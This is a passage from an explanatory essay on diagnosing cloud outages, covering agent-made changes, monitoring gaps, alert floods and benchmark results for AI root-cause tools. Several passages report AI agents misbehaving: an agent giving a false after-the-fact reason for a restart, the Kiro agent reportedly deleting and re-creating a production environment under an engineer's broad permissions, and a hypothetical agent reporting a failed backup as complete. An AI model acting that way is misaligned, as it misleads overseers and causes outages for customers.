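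Responders can also ask an agent, unlike a script, why it did something. But the agent generates its answer afterward, and the answer may not describe what led to the action. Suppose an agent in the online shop restarts the stock service because an old note recommends it. When engineers ask why, the agent replies that memory use was high. Memory use was high, but that wasn't the reason for the restart, and the engineers spend half an hour looking for a memory problem. People also give unreliable explanations, especially after a stressful night, so responders need to test both kinds of explanation against the commands that ran.

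Permissions cause a more basic difficulty, because an agent often works under the account of the person who started it. Here is an invented line from a log of administrative actions:

```text
02:14:07   user=mlopez   role=admin   action=delete-environment   result=ok
```

The line would be identical whether Lopez typed the command or an agent issued it on her behalf. If a responder phones her, she may truthfully say she hasn't deleted anything. The responder could then waste time investigating whether someone stole her password.

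### The AWS interruption and Kiro

In a disputed incident at AWS in December 2025, an AI agent reportedly had an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a short news summary, adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make such changes, but had the permissions of the engineer using it.

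Amazon rejected the report and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. In other statements that The Decoder quotes, Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before it takes any action.

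Amazon and the newspaper disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and the newspaper also reports the excessive permissions. The deletion would presumably have failed if the engineer's permissions had been narrower, and the permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair. By Cook's reasoning, the permissions and Kiro's choice were both necessary for the failure, and neither was the root cause.

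Woods and Sarter objected to this kind of argument in 1998. They had heard designers say after cockpit incidents that the system "performed as designed" and the crew had behaved erratically, while critics blamed too much automation. In their view, both sides wrongly treated people and machines as separate components, one of which must have failed, when the failure was in the coordination between them.

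Amazon reasonably points out that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption, but how often each does so matters more. An engineer who discovers she can delete a live environment will probably stop and think, and a company needs to know whether its agent is at least as likely to do the same. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Error rates for similar work with and without these tools would be more convincing.

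Someone may have approved the deletion without realizing what it would do, or someone may have turned off Kiro's requests for authorization. A clearer description of the action might have prevented the interruption in the first case, but not in the second.

The case is weak evidence that changes made by AI agents are hard to trace, because the thirteen hours covered the whole interruption, including the repair. The engineers may have known within minutes that Kiro had deleted the environment and spent the rest of the time rebuilding it. The Financial Times also linked a second incident to AI tools, but Amazon said that incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

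### More changes to search through

Agents can also make changes much faster than people, which weakens one of responders' best methods, looking for changes made just before the failure. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day to a system, spread evenly over 24 hours. The chance that an unrelated change falls in the five minutes before a failure is only about 7%, so any change in that period is a strong suspect. If agents raise the total to 2,000 a day, about seven unrelated changes will fall in every five-minute period. The harmful change may well be among them, but its timing no longer makes it stand out. The comparison that the flyingpenguin blogger wanted from Microsoft would be easy with 20 changes a day but nearly useless with 2,000.

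Searching through seven or eight suspected changes is still quick, since it takes only three perfect tests. The search is harder when two changes cause a failure together, as in the Azure gateway incident. Twenty changes in a day form 190 possible pairs, and an ideal search can find the right one in 40 minutes. With two thousand changes, there are almost two million pairs, and the search takes an hour and three-quarters, or more than six hours if the tests are right only 80% of the time.

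A company could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting how many changes its agents make at once, or by letting only one agent work on a service at a time, but it would lose some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

AI can increase the number of changes even when people make all of them. Large companies and public agencies had a series of outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, including the Microsoft 365 failure caused by a defect dating back to July. The Associated Press reported that officials had found no common cause and no sign of an attack. The reported connection with AI was indirect. AI systems had found many security flaws, and organizations were hurrying to install patches, which can break something when rushed.

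Unrelated outages will sometimes fall in the same week by chance. For example, if major outages were independent and happened at an invented average rate of one a week, four or more would fall in the same week about once a year. The November outages could still have been related, but their timing alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

A patch of this kind would probably appear in a change log as routine maintenance by a named employee, with no mention of AI. Responders can restore service without knowing who or what found the flaw, but they need to know that the change was a security patch, because rolling it back also brings back the flaw, possibly after attackers have learned about it. If the patch didn't cause the failure, rolling it back could leave the service both broken and open to attack, whereas the same mistake with an ordinary change wastes a few minutes.

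## What do monitoring tools fail to show?

Responders can rarely test a theory by looking inside the failing program, so they depend on telemetry. Sometimes nobody set up the measurement that would have settled the question. In other incidents the monitoring stops working along with the service, shows a healthy system while customers get errors, or raises so many alarms that people overlook the useful one. Collecting more data solves only part of this, because data is expensive to keep and collecting it can slow down a service that is already in trouble.

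### A shortage that the graphs did not show

In the Azure OpenAI incident of September 29, 2026, a deployment cleared an internal service's caches, which sent about 20 times the normal traffic to a shared backend service. Two defects in how the internal service read its caches made the surge worse. The backend service failed because its machines ran out of network connections, and Microsoft says its existing metrics did not effectively reveal this.

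The backend service can run out of connections while a graph of its processor use looks normal, because waiting for replies takes little processing power. It needs connections to look things up in its own cache and database, and each machine can keep only a limited number open. The number open at any moment is the number opened per second multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose a machine with a limit of 1,000 opens 100 connections a second and each lasts 0.05 seconds, so five are open at a time. With 20 times the traffic, 100 are open, which is still well under the limit. But if the traffic also overloads the cache, so that each connection lasts 0.6 seconds, the machine needs 1,200. It then can't open a connection to the database either, although the database is fine.

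By 11:30 UTC, engineers knew that connections to the cache and the database were timing out. A timeout can look the same whether the database has stopped, the network has failed or the caller has run out of connections. Engineers didn't confirm that the database was healthy until 13:55. They tried several remedies, but an automated health check kept restarting any instance of the service that couldn't connect to the database. Microsoft says the remedies could not work until engineers dealt with that check. The more specific reasons below are inferences from the mechanism.

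| Attempted remedy | Why it probably failed |
|---|---|
| Changing the number of instances | New instances needed the same database connection to pass the health check |
| Adding processing power and memory | Neither raises the limit on connections |
| Restarting instances | Automation was already doing this, and each instance came back to the same shortage |

At 15:40, engineers changed the health check so that it no longer needed the database, and the restarts stopped.

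Shortages like this are not unusual. Machines in Microsoft's email service, for example, repeatedly ran out of network ports. But somebody has to anticipate the problem for each service and choose what to measure. Microsoft has since added alerts on the cache's load and latency and updated its guidance on connection shortages.

AI systems that write software also have to anticipate the failures its logs should record. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models build applications from the same 200 specifications, then caused 13 kinds of fault in them. Depending on the model, the logs contained explicit evidence of the fault in only 5% to 14% of cases. Some applications never ran, but even among those that did, the best model's logs contained such evidence in only 21% of cases. The logs recorded a failed call to another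 service 27% of the time and a wrong clock about 1% of the time.

These figures include no applications written by people, so they don't show that AI does worse than people. Newer models have also replaced the three in the study. Asking for better logging did not solve the problem. In a separate test, the researchers removed logging and similar statements from existing code and asked the models to restore them. When they explicitly asked GPT-5.5 for better observability, it wrote more than twice as many statements, but the share of recorded details that matched the original engineers' choices fell from 33% to 20%.

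### When the monitoring goes down too

AWS runs its monitoring on an internal network, separate from the main network that carries customers' programs. On December 7, 2021, an automated attempt to add capacity to one service set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks. AWS (2021) says its operators immediately lost real-time monitoring data. They turned to logs, saw errors in the internal DNS, and finished moving DNS traffic away from the congested devices at 9:28 a.m.

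That work took most of the first two hours. It fixed the DNS errors and improved several services, but it didn't end the congestion, and the operators still had no monitoring data to help them find the main sources of traffic. The devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m., nearly seven hours after the trouble began. AWS also blames the delay on its deployment tools, which ran on the same internal network, and on its caution about breaking customers' programs, most of which were still working. The loss of monitoring therefore explains some unknown part of the seven hours.

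Facebook's engineers lost their tools and their access in October 2021. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), a blog post, traces the outage to a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network between its data centers. The backbone went down, and Facebook stopped announcing the routes to its DNS servers. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that what looked to outsiders like a DNS failure was only the first symptom.

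Facebook's engineers couldn't connect to the machines they needed to repair, and without DNS many of their diagnostic tools didn't work. The company had to send people to its data centers, where, Engadget reports, security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify. The outage lasted nearly six hours according to Reuters and more than seven according to ThousandEyes. It included a deliberately slow restart, so the lost tools and access account for only part of its length.

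The gaming platform Roblox had a much longer outage that month. Its services find one another through a program called Consul, and its telemetry systems depended on Consul too. Consul became slow on the afternoon of October 28 (Roblox, 2022). Engineers first suspected failing hardware and replaced a machine. Then they suspected heavy traffic and moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores. Restoring an earlier copy of Consul's data and cutting the number of requests it received each helped only briefly.

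The team began to look closely inside Consul only after about 36 hours. They found that write operations were waiting for one another, suspected that the new machines had made this worse, and went back to smaller ones, which didn't help either. They then traced the waiting to a feature for distributing updates. Switching it off brought write times back to normal at 15:51 on October 30, 50 hours after the first signs of trouble. Roblox had extended the feature to its traffic-routing service the day before the outage, but it had worked for a full day, so it wasn't an obvious cause. Consul also had a second, unrelated fault, which engineers worked around but didn't explain until days later.

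Roblox says the loss of telemetry severely hampered its search for the cause. It later added new measurements of Consul's internal behavior, so even working telemetry might not have shown the cause. The outage lasted 73 hours, including nearly a day to restart the platform.

### Healthy to the monitor, broken for the customer

In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues described "gray failure", in which a fault harms users but failure detectors miss it. Examples in muratbuffalo's *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) include random packet loss and memory leaks. Software can easily detect and replace a crashed server, but one that only partly works may stay in service.

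The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a monitor inside a data center that sends test requests to a service and gets prompt answers. Users outside have to go through an overloaded firewall, and their requests have been failing for an hour. The monitor's results are correct, but they don't show the failure because the test requests never pass through the firewall.

Averages can hide a failure too. Suppose one of 100 servers fails every request, so that the overall error rate is 1%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a monitor that raises an incident only when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Such a monitor would not detect this failure, but if loading a page takes 30 requests, each to a random server, 26% of page loads would include at least one failed request.

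Li and Huang (2024) argue in *Gray Failure*, a talk about experience at Microsoft Azure, that subtle faults like these tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems. They support this with case studies but don't count how many breakdowns such faults caused. The healthy-looking links in Azure West US fit the description, but many outages don't. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, for example, visitors saw plain error pages.

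A health check that tests only whether a server is running will miss one that can't reach its database. Adding the database to the check catches that problem, but every server will then fail the check when the database has trouble. If automation restarts them all, a partial failure becomes a complete one. Microsoft's repair in Sweden Central made the check less thorough. That was right for the incident, but the check may now pass an instance that loses its database connection for a reason specific to that instance.

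Health reports can also arrive too late. Servers in Kinesis, an AWS service that handles streams of data, regularly send a status message listing each portion of data they are processing. In July 2024, a few servers had so many small portions that their messages became too large to send and process on time, which also delayed messages from other servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, the management software treated healthy servers as unhealthy and moved their work elsewhere. The extra moves overloaded another component, and customers had errors and delays for nearly seven hours.

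AI services also fail in ways that ordinary checks aren't designed to find. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes services that return the standard success code but lose part of a conversation or substitute a cheaper model. Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Their data ends in February 2024, when nearly half of those AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

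An AI agent's status report can be wrong. Suppose an agent runs a nightly backup, the backup fails, and the agent writes "backup complete" anyway. A monitor that checks only whether the report arrived won't detect the failure. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the monitor receives a believable but false signal. A related study of one agent system, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), included only silent failures, so it can't show what share of agent failures are silent.

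### Too many alarms

Control rooms had too many alarms long before cloud services existed. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. Some alarms stay on permanently, and others only indicate that equipment has changed state.

David Woods treated alarms as a problem of directing attention. An alarm interrupts someone who is already busy, often with another part of the same failure. That person has to decide at a glance whether the new event matters more than the current task. A colleague can explain why a graph matters and wait for a good moment to point it out, but most alarms do neither. If the message is only "Instance x is abnormal", a real example from Huawei Cloud, the engineer can't tell whether it matters without investigating.

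The volume of alerts at large companies leaves little time to investigate each one. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 200 systems at a large internet company and found that over 70% averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. The four systems studied most closely produced about 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents in nine days, or roughly 17,000 alerts per incident. Many of the alerts came from thresholds set too low or from restarts scheduled every night. The researchers' filter removed about 95% of the alerts, which would still leave around ten a minute for a system that produces 200.

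*Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed over four million alerts at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 of its engineers. In one flood of alerts, 2,751 arrived in five hours, or about 550 an hour. Experienced engineers estimated that a team can handle at most about 200 an hour. One repeated warning, of the lowest severity, made up around 30% of the flood. Seventeen of the 18 engineers said such floods made them very tired.

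Sorting alerts by severity doesn't reliably help engineers find the cause. In a simplified example from the same study, a storage system reports a full disk, and two minutes later a database that depends on it reports that it can't save changes. The database's alerts are rated "critical" and the storage alert only "major", so an engineer who starts with the most severe alert will investigate a symptom before the full disk that caused it.

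Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of alarms, but it would also delay or hide some real failures. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), a study of people working with imperfect automation, notes that designers usually prefer false alarms to missed ones. Because real faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If software checks 1,000 components every minute and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 144 false alarms a day. With one real fault a day, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. People who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing start to ignore them.

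Chen and colleagues report far lower false-alarm rates, at 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for others. They counted formal incidents raised by monitors, whereas Yu's and Yang's teams counted individual alerts, most of which never become incidents.

### The cost of collecting more

Traces are often the most useful telemetry for following a failure between services, but they take up a lot of space. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at Alibaba produces 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day. At the paper's storage price of $0.50 per gibibyte per month, keeping 30 days of traces would cost roughly $300 million a month. A company with its own disks would presumably pay less, but few could justify keeping every trace.

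Most companies therefore keep only a sample of traces. In head sampling, software decides at the start of a request whether to trace it, before anyone can know if it will fail. Jaeger, a widely used tracing program, records 0.1% of requests by default, according to *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), and some companies record as few as 0.001%. If a service handles a million requests an hour and a fault affects one in 100,000, ten requests an hour fail. At Jaeger's default rate, engineers would get a trace of a failed request about once every 100 hours.

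Tail sampling waits until a request has finished, so it can keep the failures and discard routine successes. This saves storage, but the service still has to produce and send every trace. Someone also has to decide in advance which requests will be interesting. In the online shop, the trace that revealed the slow stock service belonged to a successful payment, so a rule that kept only failures would have discarded it. Alibaba combined both methods, yet over 30 days about 27% of its analysts' searches for a trace failed because sampling had discarded the trace.

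Collecting telemetry can also slow or stop the service being monitored. During Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, debugging systems used so much processing power that responses slowed down. Before the Kinesis failure, some AWS customers had set their programs to wait until each log message was delivered, which prevents lost messages. When the log service failed, those programs stopped working too. The alternative setting kept programs running but risked losing logs that might have explained a failure.

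On December 11, 2024, a new telemetry service took down ChatGPT. OpenAI was installing it to collect detailed measurements of its control plane, and every machine began sending the control plane resource-intensive requests. The load grew with the size of each cluster of machines, so a test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* says alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They needed the control plane to remove the service, but it was too overloaded for them to access. Full recovery took until 7:38 p.m.

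## How well do AI systems find the cause?

The best AI systems now identify the faulty component in nearly nine out of ten cases, usually within five minutes, when tested on recorded data from failures with a single known cause. Slightly older systems did much worse in live tests when two faults interacted or when the fault was in the hardware. Companies that use these tools report saving a lot of time, but most of those figures come from the companies that sell the tools, and none compares how long engineers take to reach a correct diagnosis with and without AI.

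### How a diagnostic agent works

A diagnostic agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that can use tools to query telemetry. An operations agent that also makes repairs usually begins by diagnosing the failure in the same way.

When an alert fires, software gathers information likely to be relevant. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a read-only system at Google that has about two minutes to do this before the alert reaches an engineer. It queries monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies in parallel, and looks for similar past incidents. The model then suggests possible causes, runs queries to test them, revises its list and ranks the causes that remain. Some tools also propose an action, such as a rollback.

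*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows one investigation query by query. In a demonstration shop, the inventory service's address no longer led to any running copy of the program. The cart service, which depends on inventory, reported errors, but the inventory service reported none because it no longer received requests.

The agent used GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and could only write database queries. It spent its first steps finding out what data existed. At step 12 it counted failed calls by service and found that cart was failing. At step 14 it searched the logs and found 1,291 lines showing that inventory had refused cart's connections. The useful step was then to check inventory, which had no errors of its own. Inventory's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to zero in about a minute. After looking at inventory's logs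 and its place in the system, the agent named inventory as the cause at step 31.

### Statistics, fixed procedures and past incidents

Older methods look for unusual measurements. A simple one, NSigma, calculates how far each metric has moved from its normal level:

*z* = (current value − normal average) / normal standard deviation

Suppose inventory's requests normally average 1,450 a minute with a standard deviation of 50. When they fall to zero, *z* is an extreme −29. But NSigma ranks metrics from the highest *z* to the lowest, which favors increases over decreases, and it placed this metric second to last out of 373. Ignoring the minus sign would fix this case, but it would also raise the ranking of every healthy service that had lost traffic because of a failure elsewhere.

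NSigma still does well on some faults, such as those caused by a single running copy of a program. Its first answer was right for 55% of these faults, more often than any of the five purpose-built AI agents that Bi and colleagues tested. The problem often shows up in that copy's own metrics, for example as excessive memory use.

Several of those purpose-built agents follow steps that their designers fixed in advance. One matched the inventory failure to a generic procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and it named cart as the cause. Another followed failing calls from service to service and also stopped at cart, because it inspected only the calls each service received, and inventory was receiving none.

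Another approach is to train a model on the causes of past incidents. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services at Microsoft. The researchers trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on old incidents, then gave them only the title and summary that someone had written when reporting a new one. The best model scored 4.24 out of 100 on a measure of shared wording with the engineers' own explanations. A correct answer can score poorly on this measure if it is worded differently, so the researchers also interviewed 25 engineers about incidents they had handled. Each engineer picked the best of several suggestions from each model and rated it from 1 to 5. The average rating for causes was between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on the model. One engineer was impressed that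 a model had named a cause that people found only during the postmortem. Another comment was that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation longer.

The system that Chen and colleagues built for Microsoft's email service, RCACopilot, added telemetry. Engineers write a collection routine for each type of alert, and GPT-4 summarizes what the routine finds. The system then picks five past incidents with different causes, and GPT-4 decides which of them, if any, had the same cause as the new one. It picks them with this formula, where *d* measures the difference between the two incidents' descriptions and *t* is the time between them:

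similarity = 1 / (1 + *d*) × *e*^(−0.3*t*)

If *t* is in days, an incident from ten days ago counts 5% as much as an identical one from today. This weighting suits the email service, where about 94% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days.

RCACopilot chose the right category of cause about 77% of the time. GPT-4, given no past incidents, did so about 3% of the time, though the comparison is a bit unfair because it had no access to the team's labels. On a score that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, RCACopilot reached only 0.53 out of 1. The larger limitation is that a quarter of the year's incidents belonged to a category that had not occurred before. RCACopilot can generate a new label for these, but it labeled a full disk an "I/O bottleneck", which is close but still leaves an engineer to discover that the disk was full.

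### Current scores

OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures, is one of the best-known tests of how well AI systems find the cause. When it first appeared, the best model solved about 11% of the cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). That early result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Bi and colleagues selected 90 cases from OpenRCA, its successor OpenRCA 2.0, a test called ITBench and five other collections. They gave every system the same recorded telemetry and list of components. They counted an answer as correct if the first component in it was the faulty one.

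| Approach | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | 77% |
| Agent that writes its own database queries | 73% |
| One request to a model, with a prepared summary of the data | 65% |
| Five purpose-built diagnostic agents | 16–53% |
| Seven statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| Random guess | 5.5% |

The AI figures are averages over two or three mid-priced models. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex reached 88.9%, taking just under five minutes and costing about 26 cents per case. The database agent with the same model reached 85.6% in 45 seconds. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test some of the most expensive models, so the best systems may do better.

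General agents also outperformed purpose-built ones in two other studies. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), Bi and colleagues report this result on OpenRCA under stricter grading, in which a full match can require the type of fault and its starting time as well as the component. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a general research agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet named the right component first in 90.0% of cases. General agents probably do better because a fixed procedure fails when it doesn't suit the incident, as in the shop. But Bi and colleagues didn't test this explanation by removing the fixed steps from a purpose-built agent to see whether it improved.

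Stronger models were also more consistent. Bi and colleagues ran some of the agents three times on every case. With Luna, the agents got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with only 7% to 8% with Sol. Letting a model reason for longer added only two to four percentage points.

Two other tests require an agent to identify the mechanism of a failure as well as localize it to a component. One of them, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), puts agents into a running system and breaks it in 90 different ways. The agent must write a diagnosis and then repair the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about the component, the details of the fault and the extent of the failure. The agent needs seven of the nine to pass. The same model runs some of the agents, including the one with the best score, so it sometimes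 grades its own diagnoses. Its grades agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases.

CloudIR-Bench, by Tran and colleagues, tests whether models can explain an incident without telemetry. The models see only the title and a summary of a public incident report, with any hint of the cause removed.

| Test | What the AI gets | What counts as correct | Models behind the best score | Best score |
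|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Recorded telemetry | Component | GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.9% |
| *Beyond Fault Localization* | Recorded telemetry | Component | Claude Sonnet | 90.0% |
| SREGym | A live system | Component, details and extent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% |
| CloudIR-Bench | A short text | Same meaning as the published cause | GPT-4.1 | 27.2% |

The last score comes from a manual check of three older models. Tran and colleagues graded five others, including the newer GPT-5.2, only with automatic measures of how closely the text resembled the published cause. These measures can give a wrong answer a high score. In one incident, customers could not attach files because of a configuration change in a load balancer. One model's answer gave "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads" as the cause, but it still scored well because it repeated the symptoms in words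 similar to those of the published cause.

Of the 375 explanations in the hand check, 99 were correct, and only seven of those were precise. Of the 276 counted as wrong, just 16 were refusals to answer for lack of information. These results are better evidence that AI needs telemetry than that it is bad at diagnosis, because an engineer given only a short summary would probably struggle too, and the study includes no engineers for comparison.

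### Do the tests include the hard cases?

Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194. They excluded cases with several separate faults, cases where neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault, and cases where the system was misbehaving before the fault. A fair test needs rules like these, since nobody can grade an answer when the right one is unknown. But the rules also exclude incidents like some of those that took engineers longest. The Azure gateway failure had two contributing changes, and the metrics in the Azure OpenAI incident did not effectively show the shortage of connections.

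The cases are also small. In a typical one, a random guess has about a one in 29 chance of being right. If each test reliably ruled out half the remaining candidates, finding one cause among 29 would take about five tests, compared with about ten for 1,000. Because the data is a recording, the system can't change during the search, and the agent can't restart part of it to see what happens.

SREGym fills some of these gaps. It uses a live system, to which the researchers can add noise in the form of brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. With noise, three of the four agents made correct diagnoses about ten percentage points less often. They tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality, much like engineers who fix on an early theory. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

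Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier tests lacked. Without noise, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly diagnosed 75% to 81% of the more familiar problems but only 38% of these thirteen. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and Claude Code each tried three times. Both blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk.

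Another group of problems reproduced metastable failures. In one, the researchers gave a hotel-booking application a timeout of 50 milliseconds and up to 30 retries, sent it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloaded its processors. The retries kept it overloaded afterwards. Agents reliably found the fault in the application, but no agent identified both interacting components in any of the metastable problems. In one run, Codex found the shortage of resources and then dismissed the application's role in the failure as a consequence of that shortage.

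Thirteen problems is a small sample, and Claude Code's score on them rose to 51% when the researchers added noise, probably by chance rather than because the noise helped. The models tested are also no longer the newest. In Bi's tests, moving from Luna to Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points with the same tools, so a current model would probably do better on SREGym. The tests with recorded data can't show how much better, because they leave out most of what made these problems hard.

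Neither test does much to measure how agents cope with missing telemetry. One SREGym problem disables a monitoring component along with a service that customers use, but mainly to test whether the agent prioritizes the customers. Losing most of the monitoring, as Roblox did, would be a much harder test.

When the agents misdiagnosed a failure, their repairs still worked in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Some agents recognized a symptom and applied a common remedy. Others saw that the failure had continued and tried something else. Customers benefit either way, but the incident record may list a wrong cause beside a remedy that worked, and the next agent to search for similar incidents will find that record.

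### A broken cache that looked like a shortage of servers

Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, described such mistakes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026. He said that since January he had often turned to Claude before his own monitoring dashboards, but that he still answers no when people ask whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents.

Palcuie thinks Claude is far better than people at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it to investigate rising errors on one of Anthropic's models. Within seconds, Claude found a fault in the image-processing code. It then noticed that the code had been live for weeks without trouble, so it examined the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period with the same email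 pattern. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and stopped there.

Claude did worse at interpreting a graph. To continue a conversation, a language model needs the results of processing everything said so far. Servers keep those results in a cache so they only have to process the new part. If a conversation contains 10,000 words and the user adds 100, a server with the cache processes 100 words instead of 10,100. When the cache breaks, the servers suddenly have far more work than planned, and requests start to fail.

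On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time he showed Claude this pattern, it said demand had grown and Anthropic needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this failure to Claude's instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake with failures that no note covers.

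The graph fits both explanations, so looking at it for longer would not help. A responder needs a measurement that would differ between them, such as these:

| Measurement | If more customers arrive | If the cache breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Share of prompts with saved results | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Work per prompt | Stays about the same | Rises |

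Claude could presumably have run these queries, since it ran many harder ones on New Year's Eve, but it stopped once it had a plausible explanation. People do this too. Microsoft's engineers needed three hours in November 2026 to establish that traffic had not risen, and Palcuie says a new colleague would readily accept Claude's explanation. He rejects it because he has seen the same failure many times.

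This is one engineer's experience with models from early 2026, and newer models may be more careful. His employer sells Claude, which is a reason to trust his success story a little less and his account of the failure more.

### What companies report

Even an accurate tool can waste time if its wrong answers mislead engineers. Suppose engineers normally need 60 minutes to find a cause. An agent gives an answer in one minute, and checking it takes ten. If the agent is right 85% of the time, the average search falls to 20 minutes. If it is right only a third of the time, roughly Claude Code's rate on the new SREGym problems, the average is 51 minutes, which is still faster than working without it. But if each wrong answer also leads engineers to spend another 30 minutes investigating the wrong cause, the averages rise to about 25 and 71 minutes, and the less accurate agent makes the search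 slower than it would be without an agent.

Only measurements from real incidents can show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The most impressive numbers come from Microsoft, which sells the Azure SRE Agent. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously within Microsoft in nine months and saved developers over 50,000 hours. For Azure App Service, which hosts customers' web applications, the time to mitigation fell from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to three minutes.

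The post doesn't explain how Microsoft chose or compared the incidents. The agent saved about 1.4 hours per incident, so if App Service is at all typical, most of the 40.5 hours was probably spent waiting for someone. One engineer quoted in the post praises the agent for taking over requests for larger quotas, which staff used to handle by hand. Such a request may wait a day or more for a few minutes of work and needs little diagnosis. The post also says that 89% of responses from Azure Container Apps engineers to the agent's root cause analyses were positive. Those responses measure satisfaction, and a convincing wrong answer can get a good rating until someone discovers the mistake.

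Google has stronger evidence, though it too describes its own tools and sells the Gemini models. One tool shows the on-call engineer a single likely cause and suggests how to check it. In an A/B test, where some incidents got the tool and others didn't, the mean time to mitigate fell by 10%. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or a margin of error, and a few very long incidents can distort a mean. Google also credits its AI-generated dashboards with a reduction of about 44%, but only for the incidents they support, which may be the easier ones. It doesn't say whether this figure came from an A/B test.

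Google's test measured mitigation, and the SREGym runs show that mitigation can succeed without a correct diagnosis. Neither Google nor Microsoft reports how long engineers took to reach a correct diagnosis with and without AI. A company could measure this by randomly choosing which incidents get the AI tool, recording when someone first named the cause that reviewers later confirmed, and adding up the time people spent on wrong suggestions.

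### Diagnosis without coordination

In Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, Lorin Hochstein writes that he does not expect AI to improve reliability. These tools may help less than their scores suggest, partly because responders still have to coordinate. Even if an agent identifies the faulty component in 45 seconds, people must decide whether a repair is safe, who should carry it out and what to tell customers.

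Agents could even add to the work. If four engineers each ask their own agent about the same outage, a model as inconsistent as Luna may well give them different answers. They would then have to compare four theories, all presented with evidence and equal confidence.

The tools already help with some of the communication. When Google's AI Operator can't find a cause, it posts its whole investigation where the on-call engineer can continue it. Palcuie has Claude summarize the 200 to 400 messages from a day's shift for the person taking over, and considers this perhaps the simplest benefit. This works only if responders write down what they are doing in a shared channel as they go. A good summary can also shorten a newcomer's briefing during an incident, but someone still has to give the newcomer a task.

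## Do people lose the ability to diagnose what AI normally runs?

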